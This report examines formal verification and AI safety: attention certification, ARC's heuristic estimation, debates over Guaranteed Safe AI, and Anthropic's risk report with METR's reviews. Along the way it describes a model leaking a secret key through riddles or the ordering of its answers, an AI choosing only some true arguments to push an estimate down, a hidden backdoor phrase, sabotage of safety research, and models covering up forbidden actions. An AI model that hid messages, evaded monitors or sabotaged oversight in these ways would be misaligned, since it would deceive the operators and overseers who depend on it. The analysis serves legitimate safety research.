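The method gains precision because attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head gives the first of three tokens between 45% and 70% of its attention, the second between 20% and 50%, and the third between 20% and 40%. Taken separately, these ranges allow the second token to get more attention than the first. But the first gets at least 45% and the third at least 20%, which leaves at most 35% for the second.

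One test covered two GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had described as attending to repeated words. On 60 test sentences, the first head behaved as described every time and the second did so 36 times. When very small changes were allowed, the method certified the first head's main target on all 60 sentences and the second's on only one. The published description fits both heads but is far more fragile for the second.

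The table shows how often the method certified that a token keeps the most attention. The last column gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, so it is roughly the highest rate any method could reach. The size of the allowed changes differs between rows.

| Model | Parameters | Layer | Certified | No counterexample | Strict proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test model | 1,218 | First | 85.0% | 85.0% | Yes |
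| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Second | 92.5% | 95.0% | No |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | First | 70.2% | 72.7% | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Second | 47.9% | 78.1% | No |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second | 41.1% | 90.9% | No |

For each layer after the first, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and estimates the error by sampling. There is a proven limit on that error, but it grows quickly with depth. In a four-layer test model, it was 1.15 for the second layer, 10.7 for the third and 125 for the fourth. The sampled estimate for the fourth layer, including a safety margin, was 0.06, about 2,000 times smaller. The proven limit is therefore too loose to use, and the sampled estimate is useful but isn't a proof. Gross and colleagues met the same obstacle.

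The largest network the researchers trained for their own tests has 265,000 parameters. The limits on its output were about five times tighter than those from interval bound propagation. However, they hardly moved when the input was allowed to vary ten times as much, which suggests that they mostly reflect what the network's design permits for any input.

Even a strict certificate of this kind proves only where a head attends for inputs close to a particular one, not what the head contributes to the answer or what happens on a different sentence.

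### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to use heuristic arguments instead of proofs, according to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Heuristic arguments estimate a quantity from the structure of a calculation. ARC still wants to use an understanding of a network to verify that the network won't behave dangerously in new situations.

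Mathematicians often reason this way. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview, uses the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, which is odd). If each number behaved like an independent coin flip, the answer would be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%. This estimate requires no counting, but it relies on the assumption of independence. The Riemann hypothesis supports this assumption, because it implies that the imbalance between even and odd cases grows roughly as slowly as it would for coin flips.

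For neural networks, such assumptions could deal with the errors that ruin compact proofs. An estimator may treat 10,000 unexplained errors as independent and estimate their total at about 100, unless someone points out a reason they aren't independent.

### Surprise accounting

ARC needs a way to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones, and it proposes measuring their total surprise, where lower is better. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. An explanation's total is the surprise of the facts it includes plus the surprise that remains after accounting for those facts.

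Suppose a circuit has ten inputs, each true or false, and its output is true for all 1,024 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip that came up "true", so the total is 1,024 bits. Now suppose we notice that the last step computes "A or not A", where both copies of A come from the same wire. If that step was equally likely to be "and" or "or", and each of its two inputs was equally likely to have a "not" or not, the chance of getting "or" with exactly one "not" is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The explanation therefore takes 2 bits and accounts for every output, so the total falls to 2 bits. Running the circuit on all 1,024 inputs would prove the same result, but the total would still be 1,024 bits because each output would remain unexplained.

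These values depend on what people consider a typical circuit. If "or" gates were much more common than "and" gates, for example, the explanation's total would be lower. It isn't obvious what should count as typical for a circuit, let alone for a trained language model.

### Outputs too rare to sample

ARC's main practical aim is to estimate the probability of very rare failures. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former ARC researcher, describes the problem. People have a program that detects catastrophic actions, but they can run the AI on only 10,000 inputs. If a catastrophe is much rarer than one in 10,000, they will probably never see one.

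Knowing the mechanism could help. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating each probability separately takes a few million samples, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸.

ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Jacob Hilton reported in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using the model's internals beat simple sampling. ARC then turned to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically.

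Its main result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a network of fully connected layers, like the ReLU networks in earlier sections. The paper gives a method for estimating such a network's average output without running any inputs through it.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum inside follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a known formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 2. In later layers the values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe the average, the spread, how neurons vary together, and how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes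 longer but usually gives a better estimate.

In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The current code also spends most of its running time on steps that add little to the operation count.

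The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. For events that rare, sampling does worse than always guessing zero.

But these networks are untrained, with random weights. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, describes this work as ARC's one concrete result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover trained networks. Training puts structure into the weights, and an estimator that treats the weights as random will miss it. The researchers suggest separating the structure from the remaining randomness but leave this to future work.

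### What an estimate gives up

Alignment Research Center's *Research update* compares an estimator with a proof checker, since each takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it. The checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a correct proof stays correct whatever anyone discovers later. But the estimator returns a number that depends on which arguments it has been given, so a new argument may change the estimate.

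Suppose an estimator has to guess the sum of 20 unknown digits. A digit is 4.5 on average, so the first estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If somebody shows that three of the digits are 5, 4 and 9, the estimate becomes 18 + 17 × 4.5 = 94.5. Once the estimator has all 20 digits, it gives the exact sum.

Now suppose the arguments come from an AI whose goal is a low estimate. It reveals five digits, all of them zero, and the estimate falls to 15 × 4.5 = 67.5. Everything the AI said was true, but it chose which digits to reveal. A proof checker is safe against an untrusted author because no selection of true steps can prove a false statement. An estimator needs further protection, such as an opponent who looks for arguments on the other side.

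The estimate for the catastrophe with three conditions has a similar weakness. If somebody trained the AI so that one secret phrase satisfies all three conditions at once, the true probability could be near one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC answers that such a connection must have left structure in the weights, and that a better argument would reveal it. However, ARC's researcher admits in the overview that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it.

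There may also be no way to find the structure in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that somebody can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except how it behaves. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it appears. Anyone who received a model and an estimate from an AI research assistant would then also need a trustworthy record of the model's training.

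*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, also by a former ARC researcher, raises a further objection. ARC would search for explanations of why a model performs well in training. A model that is only pretending to share its developers' aims may perform well without using its plan to betray them, so the explanation could leave the plan out. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC's answers had become much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting.

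### Interpretability teams change course

Compact proofs need an explanation that covers nearly everything in a network, because anything left out must be treated as worst-case noise. Two of the largest teams that might have produced such explanations have moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team followed in December 2026.

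*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to try to fully understand a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output. Another is that models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

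These are good reasons to put other work first, but they don't show that complete explanations are impossible. The tools Anthropic now favours can't replace the explanations a proof needs. A monitor that translates a model's internal activity into text may detect M preparing to reveal K, but it can't prove that M will never reveal K.

Tools for reading a model's internal activity may not yet improve predictions of its behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected language model behaviors and tested how changes to the prompt affected them. AI agents with such tools predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. An explanation precise enough for a proof would have to support far better predictions.

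ARC is now an exception. It still wants complete explanations, but it wants a machine to find them and doesn't need people to understand them. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

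## Why is a proved property not yet safety?

A system can do harm even if the proof about it is valid and the formal statement means exactly what its author intended. The statement may cover too little, or the real world may differ from the one it describes.

### What counts as revealing the key?

The rule "M's output never contains the string K" is precise, and a filter proved correct can enforce it. But if K is a password made of four common words, M's output can satisfy the rule and still reveal the password to a user through four riddles, one for each word.

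M can also hide K in answers that look harmless. Suppose a user asks M to put some tasks in order, and 1,024 orders are equally good. By choosing one of them, M can send log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to anyone who knows the code. Thirteen such answers, all correct, are enough to send a 128-bit key.

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI propose a partial solution, requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. M can then only give the answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit, as long as the timing carries no information. This works for a calculation with a single right answer, but not for conversation, where many replies are acceptable.

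The rule that M must answer alike whichever valid key it holds also forbids riddles and codes, but an ordinary login page would break it. If somebody types K₁, the page lets them in when the key is K₁ and turns them away when it is K₂. So a useful rule often has to allow some dependence on the key, and somebody has to decide how much. Whether a system can safely confirm or reject guesses depends on how hard the secret is to guess. A thousand different guesses have a 10% chance of finding a four-digit code, while a billion have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of finding a random 128-bit key.

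Even keeping K perfectly secret may not protect what the operator cares about. A user who never learns K might persuade M to log in to the database and delete every record, and the theorem about K would still be true.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, distinguishes four levels, the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and something can go wrong between each level and the next. He maintains a widely used tool that tests programs against stated properties, and isn't hostile to formal methods. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, makes a similar distinction in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. A proof can show that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

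### Rules about people

The second gap is wider for a rule such as "M never deceives a user". Defining this as "everything M says is true" is not enough, because a true statement can mislead. "No patient has reported side effects from this drug" is true if no patient has ever taken the drug, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

A developer could also try requiring that M's answers never make a user's beliefs less accurate. To check this, a verifier would need a model of what users believe and how they change their minds. The user may also post the answer online or put it in a speech, so the developer can't know whose beliefs to model.

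"M causes no catastrophe" is broader still. One critic gives an example that involves only software. Suppose another company's database server has an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests triggers. Engineers can prove that their own program resists attack, because they have its code. To prove that the program will never trigger the bug, they would need to know about the bug or have the code of every system the program might contact. They could forbid the program to affect anything, but then it would be useless.

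People can prove that a system causes no harm if the world behaves as a given model describes, which is what Guaranteed Safe AI proposes. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?* concludes that nobody can prove safety properties, because they are statements about the world and not about mathematical objects. This is right about unconditional claims, so the remaining dispute is about whether the world behaves as the model describes.

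### The case against world models

Let R(a) be the set of things that could really happen after an action a, and let W(a) be the set that the world model allows. The safety argument is then:

1. R(a) ⊆ W(a), which means that the model allows everything that could really happen.
2. Nothing in W(a) is a disaster.
3. Therefore nothing in R(a) is a disaster.

A proof checker can confirm the second step and the conclusion, but not the first step, which is a claim about the world. This is why Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem: somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

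One reason critics doubt the first step is that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to build a model. Even in engineering, proofs usually cover only the software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in its landing software wouldn't make that software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

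A model also needs data about the present state of the world. Google scientists have mapped a fragment of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes, and people would have to correct the map's errors by hand. If predicting an AI's effects requires a detailed model of the people it talks to, nobody will have the data soon.

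A guarantee may also stop holding over time, because a rough model can be accurate for a few seconds and badly wrong after a year. And the machine on somebody's desk may differ from the one the proof describes, because of a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is answering them. Supporters reply that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware could tie a proof to a machine, but people would then have to trust that hardware.

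Attackers make each of these problems worse because they look for the cases a model gets wrong. A 1% chance of failure may be acceptable if it comes up once. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Some critics think that only guarantees very close to 100% would be useful against the worst threats. Supporters point out that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a limit on the probability of harm, not for certainty. That is fair, but the limit has to be extremely low against a persistent attacker.

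### Models that are deliberately cautious

The main reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact, but only has to allow everything that might happen. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature.

Suppose an AI drives a car at v = 20 metres per second and rechecks its plan every half second. If the brakes can slow the car by at least b = 5 metres per second every second, the car can stop within

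v²/2b = 400/10 = 40 metres

The car travels 10 metres in half a second, so the AI may keep its speed if the road is clear for at least 50 metres. Otherwise, a simple backup system brakes. Each check covers only the next half second and confirms that the car could still stop afterwards. Repeating the check keeps the car safe for as long as the assumptions hold, which is a good answer to the objection that guarantees expire.

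The assumptions are harder to defend. On ice, b might be only 1, so the car would need 200 metres to stop and 210 metres of clear road. A model that always allows for ice is more cautious, but it would make the car useless in a city. If the model also allows for a child running out from behind any parked van, almost no speed is safe. Assuming that no child will ever run out makes the proof easy, but that assumption is false.

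So the model has to be broad enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. Supporters think this is often possible. It probably is for ice, because a sensor can measure the tyres' grip and a monitor can slow the car when the road gets slippery. The guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. This answers one critic's objection that such monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the monitor helps only if it detects the error in time, which it may not do with the child.

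Some guarantees last much longer than any simulation could. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is its speed and x is its distance from rest. If nothing adds energy, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. Supporters use this example to show that people can prove limits on a system's behaviour without predicting it in detail. Critics reply that nobody knows a similar law for a brain-sized neural network, let alone for the society around it.

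### Designing systems to be verified

Supporters also say that they want people to design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than try to verify whatever systems happen to exist. They want to keep the public away from systems whose safety nobody can prove. Their model is ordinary engineering. Very few of the world's roughly five million bridges collapse, because engineers have reliable rules for designing them. An AI that designs a bridge could supply a proof that the design follows every rule, and anyone could check the proof.

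A proof would show that the AI had followed the rules, but the rules were written for engineers who want their bridges to stand. One critic thinks that somebody who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that follows every rule. Supporters accept that current rules won't withstand powerful attackers, and want formal models that include what an attacker might do. Somebody would then have to list the possible attacks, which goes back to the first step of the safety argument.

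### Is this DNA sequence dangerous?

In the argument about DNA synthesis, the claim changed a lot between the objection and the reply. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said it would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what some of the DNA in the human body does.

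Other critics argue that the only precise way to find out what a new virus does is to simulate a human body infected with it. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation might have to cover years.

Supporters reply that nobody has to answer such a general question. One suggestion is that a biosafety board digitally sign each DNA sequence it approves, and that the machine make only sequences with a valid signature. Engineers could plausibly prove much of this, and it would be a real improvement on machines that make whatever the user asks for. However, the proof would establish only that the board approved the DNA. The board would still have to judge, without a proof, whether the DNA is dangerous.

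Another suggestion is to replace the general question with a narrower one about biology. A virus has to use its proteins to get into human cells before it can infect somebody. Scientists could therefore model each of the virus's proteins next to each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surface, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. If none of the pairs let the virus in, the virus couldn't infect anyone.

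The test is deliberately cautious, so it would reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too. Its supporters admit that the test is beyond current abilities. They see it as part of a larger defence that would also include a stock of antibodies and a system for detecting threats in the environment.

Proving that a virus can't enter human cells is a strong reply to the claim that a proof would need a simulation of the whole body. But such a virus might still harm crops or livestock, and a DNA sequence can be dangerous without being part of a virus. The model of how proteins interact could also be wrong, which would make a proof based on it unreliable. The original claim was that the DNA is harmless, and the replies replace it with the easier claim that a board approved the DNA or that a virus can't enter a human cell. Biologists would still have to judge how much harm is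 possible.

### Where each side is strongest

Supporters of formal verification have the better case when people built the system and already trust a model of it. In 2023, engineers reported that software had taken seven and a half hours to prove that a chip's division circuit was correct. Correct division can be defined without a theory of society. Critics point out that engineers still rely on simulation to test whole chips, but AI may change that as it makes proofs easier to produce.

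Even these models leave out some of the hardware's physical behaviour. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The digital model allows every one of those reads but doesn't include the electrical effect that flips the bits.

| System | What the model must describe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The processor and operating system | Faulty hardware, and signals such as timing |
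| Chip | Its circuits | Physical effects that the digital model leaves out |
| Collision-avoidance controller | How aircraft move and respond to advice | Mechanical failure, or a pilot who ignores the advice |
| Power grid | Equipment, weather and the total demand of many people | Unusual events and deliberate attacks |
| Chatbot | Anyone who might read its answers | Nobody has an accepted model of this |

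The critics' case is strongest in the last row, and supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI largely agree. They don't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or that it is suitable where the result depends on what a particular person does. A grid operator, for example, can predict the demand of a million households far better than the behaviour of one. So the approach doesn't cover a chatbot like M, although it does cover the software around M.

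One critic finds it frustrating that supporters talk about powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary, but about well-understood systems such as power grids when they argue that guarantees are feasible. Proofs about grids would still be valuable, since a dangerous AI could do less damage if important infrastructure were secure. But they wouldn't make the AI itself safe, and it might attack something else.

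Tegmark still proposes deploying verified software in place of the most powerful networks. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of what they know as code. If he is right, more of the world's AI could move into the upper rows of the table.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks AI tools without goals of their own won't stay that way. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, connecting the answer to a robot, and repeating the process in a loop. Verified tools would therefore need some way to stop people from building unverified agents out of them, and a proof about the tool doesn't provide one.

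### Have the proofs of 2026 changed anyone's mind?

Several supporters have narrowed their aims, but the clearest changes came before the huge AI-written proofs of October and November 2026.

ARIA's early summary of the Safeguarded AI programme described a gatekeeper that would "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of an AI agent. By November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the programme's tools was a formally verified firewall, as he said in ARIA's interview. It would protect the internet connections of systems such as power grids, water supplies and radar. A firewall is much easier to specify than the consequences of an agent's actions.

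Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps some broader ambitions, including models of epidemics, the climate and the economy, but suggests that people may have to verify such models for consistency instead of correctness. A machine could then confirm that the parts of a model don't contradict each other, but not that the model is true. This nearly concedes the critics' point about complex subjects, although the thesis gives other reasons for the programme's change of direction.

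Dougherty moved in the same direction. In *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, an issue of his newsletter, he tended to agree with Hatfield-Dodds that some advocates had promised too much. Late that year he renamed the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest one imperfect layer of defence among several. In an early 2026 issue, he called Safeguarded AI "controversial scifi" that he had always supported, and expected Ammann to apply it to security. He now thinks specifications of human values would fail under pressure from a powerful AI. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Omohundro would still rather close the gap between the specification and the world than settle for several imperfect layers.

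The 2026 proofs do support the optimists on one point. Some of them had predicted that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD, and it has gone well beyond that. In late 2025, Tegmark reported that AI could produce verified code for only 27% of a set of tasks in Lean. Within a year, AI agents had proved security properties of Signal, the app his group was working on.

But the critics had mostly accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs. They doubted that it would supply accurate models of biology and society, or the data to go with them. The proofs about Signal and the software libraries rely on models of processors and operating systems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies on mathematical definitions. None of these proofs needed a model of a human being, so they are little evidence of whether anyone can build one.

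A 2024 bet is a small physical test of the dispute. A critic staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. The critic wins if no such design, with at least three working copies, exists by the end of 2026. If one does, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. As the two settled the terms, somebody asked what "pick" means, and whether it would include a robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket. The bettors agreed to let a human judge settle any disputes.

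## How much of a safety argument could a machine check?

A machine can check a proof completely. It can check parts of an experiment, but very little of an argument about what a future AI might do. An AI research assistant would produce all three, as well as code.

| Output | What a machine can settle | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the statement means what the assistant claims |
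| Code | Whether it meets a specification | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
| Experimental result | Whether the same code and data give the same numbers | Whether the experiment measured the right thing, and whether the result carries over to other situations |
| Conceptual argument | Whether the conclusion follows, if somebody can write the premises formally | Whether the premises are true, and whether any are missing |

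Two studies from Anthropic in August 2026 tested AI on safety research. One used problems that benchmarks can score, and the other used a task that depends on judgement.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each one, the process was as follows:

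1. Four agents survey earlier research.
2. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, which also runs on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper describes the code accurately.
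4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scores the result and disqualifies the method if the model's general abilities have dropped significantly.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. To combine n benchmarks, the program multiplies their results and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a combined score of zero. An agent therefore can't score well if it neglects one benchmark.

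The agents reduced all ten failures. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model every time, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. They don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck.

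A machine could check some of this process rigorously. The operating system keeps the hidden benchmark away from the agents, and the scoring program rejects code that has changed since a monitor approved it. Engineers could try to prove both properties. But no proof could show that the benchmarks measure deception well. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others, so the results depend on people choosing a good set of benchmarks. The monitors' decisions also rest on judgement, and the monitors use the same model as the agents that wrote the code.

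### Which proposal is better?

Deciding what to research is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

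The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on this many pairs, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. None of the other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, clearly beat chance.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

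The human figure has limits too. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. They agreed only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues took discussion and confidence into account. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful research, so a "correct" answer is only what an expert preferred.

AI can search for a better training method once people have chosen the measurements, but it is still poor at predicting which research projects experts would choose. A proof checker can't help with this, because a proof can be valid even if the question it answers wasn't worth asking.

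### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers call a written safety argument a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, and can be a test result or a proof, for example. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

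For the secret key K, a small safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** No user can learn K from model M.
- **Evidence:** A kernel has accepted a proof that the filter blocks every message containing K.
- **Argument:** Every message from M passes through the filter, and users can learn K only from a message that contains it.

The proof is valid, but the second half of the argument is false, because M could reveal K through riddles.

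Formal methods are only one of the seven families of evidence that Lee and colleagues list, which also include experiments, expert opinion and data from real use. Safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants can use deductive reasoning because engineers build those systems to precise specifications and understand how the parts behave. But developers discover many of an AI's abilities only after training it. A safety case can also go out of date unnoticed, because a company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when the supplier changes it.

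### Anthropic's risk report

A real example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long and covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. One section, directly relevant to AI research assistants, is about whether a model might use its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic describes eight ways such harm could happen, two of which involve undermining safety research, by holding back effort or by active sabotage.

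Anthropic considers misalignment that people already know about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each type, the reasoning is roughly

expected harm = P(the model is misaligned) × (harm if nobody stops it) × P(safeguards fail)

Eight main claims support the conclusion that the risk is low. The table shows how far formal proofs could help with each.

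| Anthropic's claim | What a proof could settle | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Almost nothing | Whether tests would expose a model that hides what it can do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Almost nothing | How serious the observed behaviour could become |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that affects all behaviour is very unlikely | Almost nothing | Whether experience with other models applies to these |
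| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment in certain situations is low | Almost nothing | Whether testers have missed the situations that matter |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Whether all activity reaches a monitor, and whether sandboxes enforce their rules | Whether the monitor recognises an attack and people respond in time |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | The same | The same, when the model misbehaves everywhere |
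| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Almost nothing | Whether anybody has overlooked a threat |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Whether software enforces the rules on who can change training data | What an attacker might want and be able to do |

Claim 1 is the most important, because much of the other evidence is that severe misbehaviour hasn't been seen, which is reassuring only if models can't hide it. No available proof technique can establish claim 1 for a large language model.

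Proofs could contribute most to claim 5. For many threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that some would take place where a monitor could see them, that the monitor would detect at least one, and that people would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold with a probability of

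0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Engineers might be able to replace the 90% for the second step with a proof that no activity can bypass the monitor. The chain would then hold with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%.

Suppose a monitor catches each attempted attack with a probability of 10%. If the attempts are independent, it catches at least one of 30 with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But if the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of attack, it is no more likely to catch one of 30 attempts of that kind than a single attempt. A machine can check the calculation, but people have to judge whether the attempts would be independent.

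### What the reviewers disputed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviewed this section of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

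Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

A proof checker could have settled very little of this disagreement. A proof that every action reaches a monitor would not have shown that the monitor detects sabotage. And an argument that the risk is low because models have limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, whatever people have proved about the software around them.

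METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had made a similar criticism earlier in the year. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several supporting claims weak without more experiments. Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

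Outsiders can't easily resolve such a dispute. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, a sceptic can recheck a published Lean proof without relying on its author or a reviewer.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, would rather have investigators produce and publish much more evidence than try to confirm or refute a structured safety case. This is a good reason not to rush into formalising Anthropic's first four claims, since a precise version of a poorly understood claim could give false confidence. It is a weaker objection to proofs about monitors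 and sandboxes, whose rules engineers can already state precisely.

### The secret-key argument in Lean

Suppose an assistant manages to prove that M's replies never contain the key K. The conclusion people want is that M won't let users harm the operator by leaking K. To get from the proof to that conclusion, they need five premises:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The formal statement is faithful to the claim about M's replies.
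3. The deployed weights are the verified ones.
4. The property prevents the harm.
5. The world model holds.

A proof assistant can check that the conclusion follows from these premises. In Lean, the argument could look like this:

```
theorem key_safe (A S V D W H : Prop)
    (accepted : A) (sound : A → S) (faithful : S → V)
    (sameWeights : V → D) (prevents : D → W → H)
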